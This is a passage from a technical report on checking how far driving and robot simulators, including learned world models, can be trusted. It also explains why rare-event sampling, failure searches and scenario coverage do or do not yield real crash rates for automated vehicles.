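To bring the second term down to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 matched runs without a disagreement, which is the amount of track testing the simulation was supposed to replace. Bounding the disagreement rate at one in a million would require about 3 million runs, or more than 300 years of testing at the Californian track team's pace of 25 runs a day. In a small study, one failure among 15 simulated passes is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, even if each run counts as independent.

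Developers cannot close this gap by counting matched runs. Methods that use a few real trials to correct a simulator's estimate, covered in a later section, do not remove the problem for very rare failures. The rest of the argument has to come from understanding why the simulator should be accurate.

### Reasoning between and beyond the tested points

For braking, physics provides much of this knowledge. On a dry road, braking distance grows smoothly with the square of the speed, so if the simulated and real distances match at 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h, they will almost certainly match at 45. Distances are also more informative than verdicts. Suppose the simulated robotaxi stops 3.8 metres short of the pedestrian, and the simulated and real stopping points never differed by more than a metre in 60 matched runs. The real vehicle would hit the pedestrian only if the error were almost four times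 as large as any the developer has seen. A pass with a wide margin therefore deserves more trust than a pass with a narrow one, even though both appear in the same cell of the table.

This reasoning fails for perception, where errors can be sudden. On the Californian track, the car hit the dummy once, after braking and then repeatedly inching forward while the dummy hesitated. When Fremont and colleagues replayed the recording, they found that the driving software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in a second, which is several times the robotaxi's margin. The runs in which detection worked would have shown no sign of this failure, however precisely the developer had measured the stopping distances.

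Component tests can measure perception errors on much larger samples than matched runs can. For example, a developer can replay thousands of recorded night-time approaches to the software and count how often it recognises the pedestrian too late. The developer then needs matched runs mainly to confirm that the simulation handles braking and timing correctly.

A simulator built from well-tested components can still be wrong as a whole. *A study on the transformation of virtual validation methods* (Freyer and Düser, 2023) attributes this partly to how the work is organised. Different specialists build and check the separate models, and each knows only the conditions under which their own model holds, so someone still has to demonstrate what the assembled simulation can do. If the brake model is valid on dry roads up to 60 km/h and the camera model only up to 40 km/h, the combination is valid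 only up to 40 km/h.

Errors in different components can also occur together. In the previous section's example, where the robotaxi had 20 metres to stop, a longer delay and weaker brakes each caused a collision at under 10 km/h on its own. Two teams testing these components separately would each have reported a minor problem. If the two occur together, as they might on a cold, wet night, the car needs 24.4 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at 26 km/h.

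Matched runs provide much less evidence about conditions outside the tested range. In the indoor experiment, the camera-based network learned to drive in one room and passed all ten of its real runs there. Lambertenghi and colleagues then moved the car to a room with a different floor colour, narrower lane markings, no centre line and a more cluttered background. The network failed all three real runs but passed all three in the simulator. The modular system, which used depth readings instead of camera images, passed in the new room, as it had on the easy track in the old one. Whether a result carries over therefore depends on which component the change affects.

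A developer should therefore set the limits separately for each component, such as the range of street lighting for the camera and the range of road grip for the brakes. Interpolating between tested values is reasonable where the physics is smooth. Values beyond the tested range need new matched runs, and so does any condition that nobody listed. Even a condition as easy to overlook as a slight slope can matter. Fremont and colleagues noticed that their simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not correctly model driving slightly uphill.

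Their counts also depend on the software they tested, a January 2019 version of the open-source driving system Apollo. A current system would produce different counts, though the procedure would be much the same.

### Robots that rank well

People who develop robot arms often use simulation just to choose which of several versions of the control software to try on the real arm. For this, the simulator only has to rank the versions correctly. Researchers commonly check the ranking with two numbers. The correlation coefficient is 1 if the simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each version, the researcher takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any version the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these values over all versions. A value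 of zero means that the ranking is entirely correct.

The following invented example has five versions of the software and two simulators.

| Version | Real success | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| B | 80% | 97% | 88% |
| C | 70% | 95% | 68% |
| D | 50% | 90% | 53% |
| E | 30% | 85% | 31% |
| Correlation with real success | | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0 points | 4 points |
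| Average error in success rate | | 29 points | 4 points |

Simulator X does better on both ranking measures, so a developer who wants to pick the best version should use it. But version A fails once in a hundred attempts in simulator X and once in ten on the real arm. Simulator Y puts the best two versions in the wrong order, though its success rates are much closer to the real ones.

Correlation can't reveal X's error, because adding a constant to all the simulated rates or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves it unchanged. The right constant and multiplier would convert the simulated rates into real ones, but finding them takes real trials, and the converted rates are only as reliable as those trials. Even after fifty real attempts without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is 5.8%.

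The range of success rates is a problem too. In the example, they run from 30% to 90%, so a rough simulation of the task is enough to rank the versions. A safety claim compares versions that all succeed more than 99.9% of the time and whose remaining failures have unusual causes, such as a reflective sleeve that interferes with the camera. The simulator may not include reflective sleeves. A high correlation among mediocre versions is no evidence that the simulator would rank such good versions correctly, let alone predict their failure rates accurately.

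Ranking is still useful for choosing which real tests to run when only a few are possible. On the Californian track, 5 of the 8 runs chosen from simulated failures were unsafe, although only about 2% of the simulated variations had failed. Stocco and colleagues found that choosing tests by the driving network's uncertainty in simulation could halve the number of physical tests needed. In both cases, the simulator helped choose tests but did not provide a failure rate suitable for a safety case.

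With robots, developers also have to check what the success rate measures. Most robot benchmarks count whether the arm completed its task, such as putting a box on a shelf. An arm may drop the box without endangering anyone, or place every box correctly while swinging through the space where a worker is reaching.

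## Checking simulators that are learned from recorded data

Programmers wrote most of the simulators described so far by hand, specifying how tyres grip and how light reaches a camera. Newer simulators learn much of this from recordings. Their images often look more realistic, but a developer who finds a mismatch may have no brake setting or camera model to correct, because the error is somewhere among millions of learned numbers. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that an observation is still synthetic even if its appearance comes from real measurements. Learned simulators therefore need matched runs like any other simulator, and some checks of their own.

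### From a recording to a world that responds

A recorded drive can be used to rebuild the street in three dimensions. In Gaussian splatting, the software uses the drive's camera images and laser (lidar) readings to fill the space with a great many small, blurry, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. To draw an image, it projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back. It repeatedly compares the result with the recorded image and adjusts the blobs until the two nearly match. An older form of neural rendering uses a network that gives the colour and density of every point in space, and the software combines these values along each pixel's line of sight. Both methods can draw the street from positions where the camera never was, such as a metre to the left.

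In a scene rebuilt from a recorded drive, the other cars move as they did when they were recorded. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic doesn't react to what the self-driving car does. A learned traffic model makes the traffic respond. It uses the map and everyone's recent movements to predict a range of likely next moves for each road user, picks one at random, weighted by probability, and repeats this several times a second.

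World models also generate the sensor images. Many use diffusion, in which a network turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps, guided by earlier images and the car's latest action. The driving software reacts to the new image, and its next action guides the next image.

The most prominent example in driving is the Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that had learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's driving, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way (a later section covers such replays). They can also change the layout, meaning the roads, traffic lights and other road users, or describe what they want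 in words, such as a different time of day, snow or an entirely invented scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Outsiders therefore could not tell how often Waymo's software behaves in these scenes as it would on the road, although the scenes looked convincing.

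Open simulators are easier to examine. AlpaSim, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, runs the driving software, the renderer, the traffic, the car's controller and the physics as separate programs, so a developer can replace one and keep the rest. It came with about 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes replacing the reconstructed images with images generated by a world model, OmniDreams. At each step, AlpaSim calculates where everyone is, and the software draws these positions as a diagram of lane lines and boxes. OmniDreams turns the diagram into camera images, guided by a text description of the weather and light, so it controls how the street looks but not where the car goes.

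When an engineer asks for snow, the text prompt changes what the cameras show, but a separate program calculates how the car moves. Unless the engineer also lowers the road grip in that program, the car will brake on the snowy road as if it were dry.

### Whether the driving software responds alike

The most basic check is to run the same perception software on a recorded clip and on a generated version of it, and compare what it detects. For the night-time claim about the invented robotaxi, the check compares the distances at which the software recognises the pedestrian in the two versions.

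General image-quality scores are a poor substitute for this check. NVIDIA ran a ready-made vehicle detector on the output of several versions of OmniDreams and also calculated the Fréchet video distance, a common measure of how much a set of generated videos differs statistically from real ones. Higher detection scores and lower distances are better.

| Version of the world model | Distance from real video | Vehicle detection score |
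|---|---|---|
| Generates a whole clip at once, so cannot respond to the car | 26.8 | 0.378 |
| Intermediate version that generates step by step | 31.7 | 0.221 |
| Final version | 24.8 | 0.400 |
| Final version with a faster image decoder | 45.4 | 0.376 |

Between the first two versions, the video distance rose by 18% and the detection score fell by 42%. Between the last two, the video distance rose by 83% and the detection score fell by only 6%. A developer who chose a version by its video distance could therefore lose much of what the detector relies on without noticing.

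The detection scores have limits too. The comparison omits the detector's score on the recorded clips, so it doesn't separate the generator's errors from the detector's. The score also tolerates errors in distance, even though a braking claim depends on distance. A variant that penalises those errors gives the final version 0.255 instead of 0.400. The detector was not the one in any particular car, so the developer has to repeat the check with the software named in the claim.

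A world model that generates both camera images and lidar readings can also be checked without a recording, by comparing the two. If the camera image shows a pedestrian 20 metres away and the nearest object in the lidar readings is 26 metres away, at least one of them is wrong.

### Leaving the recorded path

A reconstruction contains only what the cameras captured. If the recorded car drove past a parked van, the cameras may never have covered the pavement behind it. If the simulated car then takes a different path from which that pavement should be visible, the software has no recording of it, and the image shows blur, ghosting or holes. Waymo argues that its world model avoids this problem because it can generate what is missing.

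NVIDIA's measurements support the argument as far as appearance goes. Its researchers let driving software steer freely in simulation, saved the routes, and rendered each one with both OmniDreams and the reconstruction. They grouped the videos by the simulated route's average distance from the recorded route. Close to the recorded route, the two were about equally realistic. Farther away, the reconstruction's video distance rose sharply, while OmniDreams's rose much less.

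But the video distance measures only whether a scene looks like real driving. OmniDreams may show an empty pavement behind the van, which looks real even if a child was standing there. A world model can therefore make errors that are invisible, whereas a reconstruction's errors are usually visible. This hardly matters when inventing a new test scene, but it does when showing what would have happened in a recorded one. A better check is to drive the same street twice in different lanes, build the scene from the first drive, and compare it with the second, at least for things that do not move.

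Quality also declines over a run, because each image is generated partly from earlier ones. In 20-second runs, the video distance (lower is better) of the final training method rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. Genie 4, a newer model released in October, can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. A consistent scene may still be inaccurate, so developers should compare results by when the critical moment occurs in the run. For example, the simulation is worse when a pedestrian steps out after 18 seconds than after three.

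### Whether actions have the right effect

A world model can produce attractive video while largely ignoring what the machine does. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 324,000 short generated segments of robot-arm video from a public competition, joined them into longer episodes, and had people rate whether each episode ended as the real one had. They then tested which automatic measures agreed with the human ratings. Measures of background and texture stability, on which a video with no movement scores very well, correlated negatively with the ratings (−0.45 and −0.42).

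How the arm's actions were fed into the network made a large difference. On a measure of how closely the generated arm followed the real path, a model without any action input scored 0.158. A common way of feeding in the actions raised the score only to 0.162, while drawing them as a map aligned with the image raised it to 0.353. The first two models would both barely react to a command to stop.

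For a car, the equivalent check is to command a hard stop from several speeds and measure the stopping distance in the generated images. *ReactDrive* (2026), which presents a driving world model, applies a similar check. It changes the car's recorded route, for instance to a right turn, and measures how far the car in the generated video strays from the new route.

Timing also needs checking, because OmniDreams produces its four-camera images in batches of 16, which cover 0.53 seconds, and AlpaSim fixes the paths of the car and the other road users until the next batch. A robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h covers 7.4 metres in that time. In the earlier example, it needed 16.2 metres to stop and had 20. If the pedestrian appears just after a batch begins, the simulated car hits them at about 27 km/h, although the real one would have stopped. The delay causes a false alarm in this example, but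 it could also hide failures, because another driver cannot swerve into the robotaxi's lane halfway through a batch.

### Whether other road users react plausibly

Replayed traffic causes its own false alarms, because a vehicle that only follows its recording may run into an automated car that brakes earlier than the recorded one did. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested this with scenarios in which the automated vehicle departs from the recording. Replay led to many collisions, and every learned traffic model in the test greatly reduced them.

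Learned models can also fail to react. In an example from *Beyond Simulation* (2025), the automated car repeats its recorded stop at a yellow light, and the vehicle behind, controlled by a learned model, does not react and hits it. The models tested in the paper were biased towards situations in which they controlled every vehicle, including the automated one.

The usual realism score for traffic models is a poor measure of how well they react. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition, each model simulates the same situation many times. It scores higher if its simulations make the real outcome likely, judged by speeds and accelerations, distances and collisions between road users, and position on the road (*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, 2026). A model can do well by imitating ordinary driving, but *ReactSim-Bench*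 found that some models with better realism scores reacted worse when the automated vehicle did something new. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, had a higher collision rate than agents that had learned mostly by driving against copies of themselves.

A low collision rate is not enough to validate a learned simulator. *AutoWorld* (2026) put cars driven by separate planning software among simulated traffic. With a rule-based planner, the car's collision rate with other vehicles was 10.5% in traffic generated by the AutoWorld model and 34.5% in traffic generated by an earlier model, Nexus. Even the lower rate is far above what people see in ordinary traffic. But if a developer kept training the model until the collisions disappeared, the simulated drivers might make room for the automated car every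 time, even when real drivers would be looking at their phones, and the simulator would create false confidence. The developer should instead compare particular reactions with recorded ones, such as how long following drivers take to brake and how many refuse to let a merging car in.

### Whether closed-loop results match

Even if each of these checks succeeds, the verdicts may differ once everything runs together. NVIDIA tested four versions of driving software in 501 scenes, using both OmniDreams and the reconstruction. The four versions ranked in the same order in both simulators by their rate of collisions and road departures. NVIDIA considers this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world, because the reconstruction is close to the recording as long as the car stays near the recorded route.

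That conclusion is too strong, because the reference was another simulator. The comparison also counted incidents only within four metres of the recorded route, where the two simulators look most alike. Both sets of runs used the same traffic and physics programs, so the comparison would not reveal errors in them. Three of the four versions were the same software with four, two and one cameras, which are easy to rank correctly. The experiment does show that changing the renderer did not change the ranking, which is useful but much weaker evidence than agreement with real drives would be.

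Researchers working on robots have made more comparisons with reality, because a robot can repeat a failed grasp safely and at little expense. They run a policy, the software that turns camera images into movements, inside a video world model, which shows the policy the results of its movements. The world model in an early attempt, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), reproduced the arm's motion well but had trouble with the objects the arm touched. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used Google DeepMind's video model Veo and checked its predictions in more than 1,600 real trials with a two-armed robot. Veo's predictions ranked eight versions of the policy accurately. They also showed which changes to a scene would harm the policy's performance most, with unfamiliar objects the worst and added soft toys the least.

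Later studies report similar or better agreement, but their correlations are not directly comparable, partly because the policy responds to the generated images in some studies but not in others.

| Study | Reference | Policy responds to generated images | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | Real robot | Yes | 0.86 (one policy, different scene changes) |
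| *PlayWorld* (2026) | Real robot | Yes | 0.88 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) | Real robot | No | 0.98 (six policies) |
| *DreamTrue* (2026) | Physics simulator | No | 0.94 (rank correlation) |

In the last two studies, the world model received a complete sequence of movements and only had to generate what followed. This easier test shows whether the model predicts the consequences of given movements, but not what the policy would have done after a misleading image.

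The success rates are less accurate than the rankings. Veo's predictions were lower than the real rates, while both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier than they were. The errors therefore have no consistent direction that a developer could allow for. In *DreamTrue*, an existing world model tended to show failed grasps as successes, and the line fitted to its results assigns a success rate of about 9% to a policy that always fails. Extra training on the outcomes of different movements cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Even the smaller error is hundreds of times too large to support a claim about a failure rate of one in 10,000.

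People or a model must also judge the generated videos. Ma and colleagues trained a model that gave the same rating as people, on a four-point scale, for 87.8% of videos. That is good enough to compare world models, but a rare failure can easily go unnoticed among the other 12%.

Agreement with real results also doesn't automatically carry over to faster settings. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three robot policies in five world models. With only two noise-removal steps, some of the models ranked two of the policies in the opposite order from their real performance. Waymo also has a more efficient variant of its world model for long scenes. A developer who runs tests on a faster variant needs to validate that variant, even if the full model has already been validated.

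### When the check reuses the training data

A learned simulator can look more accurate than it is if it is checked against recordings it was trained on. In the extreme case, comparing a reconstruction with the images it was fitted to mostly measures how well the fitting worked. Holding back some images from the same drive is only slightly better, because the neighbouring images used for fitting show nearly the same view.

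Developers of world models usually hold back entire clips from training. NVIDIA set aside 5,000 of its 1.14 million clips, balanced to include snow, construction zones and accident scenes. Ma and colleagues made sure that no test episode appeared in the training data. These precautions rule out simple memorisation, but Ma and colleagues' test episodes came from the same eight tasks as their training data. Developers should hold back whole cities to support a claim about a new city, and a whole winter to support a claim about winter.

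Broad pre-training makes it harder to check a learned simulator against data that was not used to train it. A developer who starts from a general video model may not know which videos it was trained on, and these could include the streets, or even the public recordings, used for the check. The simplest way to avoid this is to use recordings made after the training ended.

Driving software can also score well in a simulator because it was developed from that simulator or trained on scenes made for it. One of the four versions in NVIDIA's comparison was developed from OmniDreams itself. It also came first under the reconstruction, which makes an unfair advantage less likely, but software and a simulator with a common origin may share weaknesses that testing one in the other won't reveal. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a small open driving policy that did better in AlpaSim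 than two of NVIDIA's own. About 7 of its 1,800 hours of training data were reconstructed scenes made for AlpaSim. These hours may have taught it to cope with the renderer's quirks, though its competitive results on five other benchmarks count against this. Retraining without them would show whether they made a difference.

A similar bias can arise without any shared data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits an error in the simulator. The correlation a developer measured for versions 1 to 11 of the robotaxi's software may therefore not hold for version 12, especially if version 12 was trained in the simulator.

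### Events that nobody has recorded

The generated elephant raises the opposite problem, because there may be no recording to compare it with. *ReactDrive* shows that this also happens in ordinary traffic. While the car follows its recorded route, the researchers can measure how far other road users deviate from their recorded behaviour. Once the route changes, nobody knows what the others would have done, so the researchers asked people which videos looked more convincing. People can recognise a car that melts into a wall, but they are poor judges of whether a driver would have braked half a second later.

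Developers can still check parts of such an event. They can compare how well the vehicle detects generated and recorded cows and horses, or put a large inflatable animal on a test track. They can also take a rare event that has been recorded, such as a mattress falling off a car, remove all examples of it from the training data, and see how well the model generates it. If the model fails on recorded events, the developer has no reason to trust it on unrecorded ones. Success is encouraging, though the mattress may resemble the rest of the training data more than the elephant does.

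Waymo would reply that this is why it uses broad pre-training. It argues that simulators trained only on a company's own driving learn from limited experience, that no fleet can find every unusual case on the road, and that its engineers can generate situations its cars have never met. This argument is convincing for finding faults, because engineers can follow up a generated failure and it matters little how unrealistic the other scenes were.

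The Veo study tested the safety of a robot's policy by running it in generated scenes that contained hazards. In one scene, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, a fault the simulation revealed without putting a real person at risk. In another, it closed a laptop as instructed, with a pair of scissors still inside. When the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way.

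Estimating a collision rate requires much more than finding faults. Suppose a robotaxi's developer generates 10,000 night-time crossings, asking for dark clothing, rain and glare, and the car hits the pedestrian in 50 of them. Engineers repeat 20 of the collisions on a track with a dummy, and 12 happen again. They have found real faults, but 0.5% is not the car's collision rate, because asking for twice as much rain would have given a different number. Leaving the mix of conditions to the model would not solve this, since its training data may not match how often those conditions occur on the road. NVIDIA deliberately gave extra weight to rare weather, construction zones and vulnerable road users when training OmniDreams, and general video collections probably show tornadoes more often than commuters encounter them.

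The 9,950 passes are no easier to interpret, because the developer would need matched runs to tell how many of them would fail in reality, and it has none for the elephant.

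## Estimating the rate of rare crashes by simulation

To turn simulated tests into a failure rate, a developer has to know how often each scenario occurs in real use and apply those frequencies either in choosing the tests or in weighting the results.

### Drawing scenarios at random

The simplest method, random sampling, applies it when choosing the tests. The simulator draws each scenario as often as it occurs in the operational profile, and the share of runs that end in a crash estimates the probability of failure per scenario. If the true rate is p and the developer makes N runs, the typical error, as a fraction of p, is about

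relative error ≈ 1 / √(N × p)

N × p is the expected number of crashes, so the precision of the estimate depends on the number of crashes rather than the number of runs. A hundred crashes give an error of about 10%. If the true rate is 2 crashes per million scenarios, collecting a hundred takes 50 million runs. The detailed simulators in the tests by Sorokin and colleagues take tens of seconds to several minutes per scenario. At 30 seconds a run, 50 million runs would take one simulator 47 years, or a thousand simulators two and a half weeks. A large company could do that once, but probably not for every software version.

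### Testing the hard scenarios more often

Importance sampling makes better use of the runs. The developer tests hard scenarios more often than they occur, and corrects for this by giving each result a weight:

weight = real frequency / test frequency

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of runs.

Suppose that a dangerous cut-in occurs in one of every 10,000 of the invented robotaxi's scenarios, and that the developer includes one in half of 10,000 test runs. The taxi fails in 2% of the 5,000 cut-ins, which is 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, so the weights add up to 0.02. Dividing by 10,000 runs gives 2 failures per million scenarios. With random sampling, the developer would have needed 5,000 times as many runs to collect 100 failures.

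The other 5,000 runs were ordinary driving, with no failures. Each has a weight of 0.9999 / 0.5, or about 2, so a single failure among them would have added 200 per million to the estimate, a hundred times as much as all the cut-in failures together. Five thousand runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that ordinary driving fails less than 600 times per million. The estimate of 2 per million therefore covers only cut-in failures, and the developer needs some other reason to believe that ordinary driving adds little to it. That belief is open to doubt, because *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* cites a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand.

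For the same reason, every scenario that can end in a crash must have some chance of coming up in the tests. If the developer tested only cut-ins, the estimate would omit failures in ordinary driving, however common they were.

### What more runs cannot correct

Suppose that the dangerous cut-in really occurs three times in 10,000 scenarios. The correct weight is then 0.0006 and the true rate is 6 per million. The simulation would look no different, because the taxi would still fail in 2% of the cut-ins however many runs the developer added.

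The frequency of the cut-in has to be estimated from recordings of real traffic, which contain few examples of rare events. If a developer finds two such cut-ins in 20,000 recorded scenarios, a reasonable estimate is one in 10,000, but the data are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true frequency of up to 3.6 in 10,000.

The simulator may also be wrong about what happens in a cut-in, which gives three sources of error in all.

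| Source of error | Example | Effect on the estimate of 2 per million | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Chance alone could have produced 80 or 120 failures | Estimate between 1.6 and 2.4 | More simulated runs |
| Wrong operational profile | The cut-in occurs three times in 10,000 scenarios | True rate is 6 | More recordings of real traffic |
| Wrong simulated outcome | The real taxi fails in 5% of the cut-ins | True rate is 5 | Matched runs and a better simulator |

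Running more simulations reduces only the sampling noise. The other two errors multiply, so if both examples held, the true rate would be 15 per million. A hundred times as many runs would narrow the estimate to between 1.96 and 2.04 per million, but this precise-looking estimate would still be too low by a factor of more than seven.

### Software that finds the hard scenarios

In the cut-in example, somebody already knew which scenario was dangerous. Often nobody does, and between 2018 and 2023 researchers developed methods that learn which scenarios to sample. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) is an early example. The researchers trained a model of human drivers on recordings of American highway traffic and tested a deep-learning driving system among these simulated drivers. They simulated a batch of scenarios,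 picked out the runs with the shortest time-to-collision, shifted the sampling towards similar scenarios, and repeated the process. The final batch, weighted to correct for the shifted sampling, gave the estimate.

This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. O'Kelly and colleagues also stated that the rate is meaningful only insofar as the underlying distribution of traffic can be estimated from data.

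Long drives make the weighting harder. The weight of a run is the product of one ratio for every movement of every vehicle. If the test traffic made each of 100 successive movements 10% more likely than real traffic does, the run's weight would be about 1/14,000. Other runs would have enormous weights, and a few of them would dominate the estimate.

Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by leaving nearly all of the traffic unchanged. Only one vehicle at a time makes a hostile move, at a few selected moments, so almost every ratio equals one. A neural network learned when to make the move, and its training skipped the moments when no crash was possible, which made up more than 99% of the total.

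On a simulated two-lane highway, the automated car crashed in about 1 in 310 of these hostile tests and in about 1 in 6.3 million ordinary ones. After weighting, the two rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 hostile tests instead of 190 million ordinary ones. Feng and colleagues then put a real Lincoln, running the open-source driving system Autoware, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each.

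These are impressive savings, but the method's estimates are "unbiased" only relative to simulated ordinary traffic, so any error in that traffic carries over to the estimates. When Feng and colleagues trained the network in a more conventional way, on data from its own current behaviour, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. They could detect this because they had also simulated 234 million ordinary runs for comparison. A developer who used the method to avoid those runs would have no such comparison.

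In October 2026, the same group at the University of Michigan published a follow-up, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, which describes about 3,500 simulated laps of the university's test track by a recent version of Autoware. The weighted estimate was 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan. To check the traffic model, the researchers ran it with only simulated human drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash records.

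That check is weaker than it looks. According to Part I of the study, the researchers had adjusted the frequency of simulated human errors, such as overlooking a neighbouring vehicle, until the mix of crashes came close to the real statistics. The agreement is therefore partly a result of that adjustment. The check also concerns crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated car that brakes early and waits a long time. The estimate leaves out crashes caused by perception errors, because the simulation gave Autoware the true position of every object.

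Errors in the traffic model are unlikely to amount to a factor of 1,000, so they don't account for Autoware's poor result. For a car about as safe as a human driver, though, the same errors could determine whether the estimate comes out above or below the human rate.

### Reaching a crash in stages

Subset simulation avoids having to design hostile traffic. It reaches a rare crash through a chain of less rare events, each common enough to estimate from a modest number of runs, and multiplies their probabilities:

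P(crash) = P(close) × P(closer, given close) × … × P(crash, given the closest stage)

*On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describes the procedure. For example, a developer might draw 1,000 scenarios from the operational profile, simulate them and keep the 100 that came closest to a collision. The software then makes small random changes to these 100, such as to a speed or a gap. It proposes changes according to the profile and accepts a new scenario only if it comes at least as close to a collision as the mildest of the 100. Once there are 1,000 scenarios again, the software keeps the 100 closest to a collision and repeats the process.

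If 200 of the 1,000 scenarios end in a collision after five such cuts, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.2, or 2 per million. This takes about 5,500 runs, whereas random sampling would need 500,000 on average to produce one collision. The estimate is noisier than it would be if the scenarios were independent, because the later ones all descend from a few early ones and resemble each other.

The method needs a number that ranks runs by how close they come to a collision, and the choice of number affects which runs the search keeps. A car closing on a slower vehicle at 10 m/s from 25 metres away has the same time-to-collision, 2.5 seconds, as one closing at 20 m/s from 50 metres. But the first car has to brake at 2 m/s² to avoid a collision and the second at 4 m/s², so on a slippery road only the second may be unable to brake hard enough. A search that ranks by time-to-collision treats the two as equal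 and may discard the one that leads to the crash.

Åsljung and colleagues compared several such measures in simulated cut-ins, using an adaptive cruise control system that keeps a set distance to the vehicle ahead and could also make emergency stops. All the measures gave estimates fairly close to the actual failure rate, though some were more precise than others. Measures of how near the car was to the point where it could no longer avoid a collision did a little better than the rest. The thesis reports a similar preference for extreme value estimates, which a later section covers.

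A cruise control that receives accurate measurements suits this kind of search because its collisions develop gradually. Perception failures can be sudden, and then no measure of closeness to a collision would guide the search towards them. Developers can partly avoid this problem by also ranking runs on perception, for example by how late the software recognised a pedestrian.

### Why a list of failures is not a rate

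Many testing tools look for failures without estimating how often they would occur. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied two such tools to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In simulation, a vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while the test program added errors to the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position.

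| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning that seeks likely errors causing a collision | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model trained repeatedly on the most dangerous runs | 300 | 3.1% |

The truck's software was the same each time, so the percentages describe the search methods. In preliminary tuning, changing one setting of the reinforcement-learning search lowered its collision share from 96% to 3%. Only the first row gives information about the collision rate. Its 2,000 runs without a collision show only that the rate under these random errors is below about 0.15%, so it could be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

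Weighting could turn such results into a rate only if the search recorded how likely it was to choose each scenario and had some chance of reaching every kind of failure. A search that keeps whatever was most dangerous has no such probabilities. It may also get stuck on collisions that all follow one pattern, as the reinforcement-learning search tended to do. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures. In the truck test, the random errors were also deliberately as large as a specification would allow, so even a properly weighted result would have described a sensor that only just met the specification.

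Multi-fidelity testing, which combines fast and detailed simulators, is among the more recent approaches, but so far it does not give a crash rate either. The method of Sorokin and colleagues made 31% fewer detailed runs than testing in the detailed simulator alone, but its output is a list of scenarios derived from earlier ones that were selected for being dangerous. Engineers can use the list to fix failures, but dividing its length by the number of runs would give a figure that rises whenever the search improves, even if the car stays the same. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that publish failure rates of this kind without showing that they reflect real-world outcomes.

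### Why covering every type of scenario is not enough

Another common approach is to list the types of scenario in the ODD and test until every type is covered. The Michigan study includes such a test, which covers 14 driving skills such as responding to a cut-in or merging into a roundabout. These skills address collision types that account for 63.3% of the crashes reported in one Michigan county, so more than a third were of other types.

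Passing a test also doesn't show that a car can handle every case of the type tested. Autoware passed the cut-in test by avoiding a collision in all 36 cases, three times each. The method assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar cases, and in the cut-in example it sets the chance of a hidden failure among them to zero. Without that assumption, passing 36 randomly drawn cut-ins would show only that the car fails in fewer than 8% of them. The laps through simulated traffic revealed the kind of failure that separate test cases can miss. In a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck, but only when an entering vehicle was in one particular position relative to it. The developers have since fixed the fault.

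In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues argue that coverage cannot, even in principle, be converted into a probability of failure, because it measures which parts of the scenario space the tests have visited. Coverage also depends on how finely the space is divided, so a developer can reach 100% sooner by counting all cut-ins as one type.

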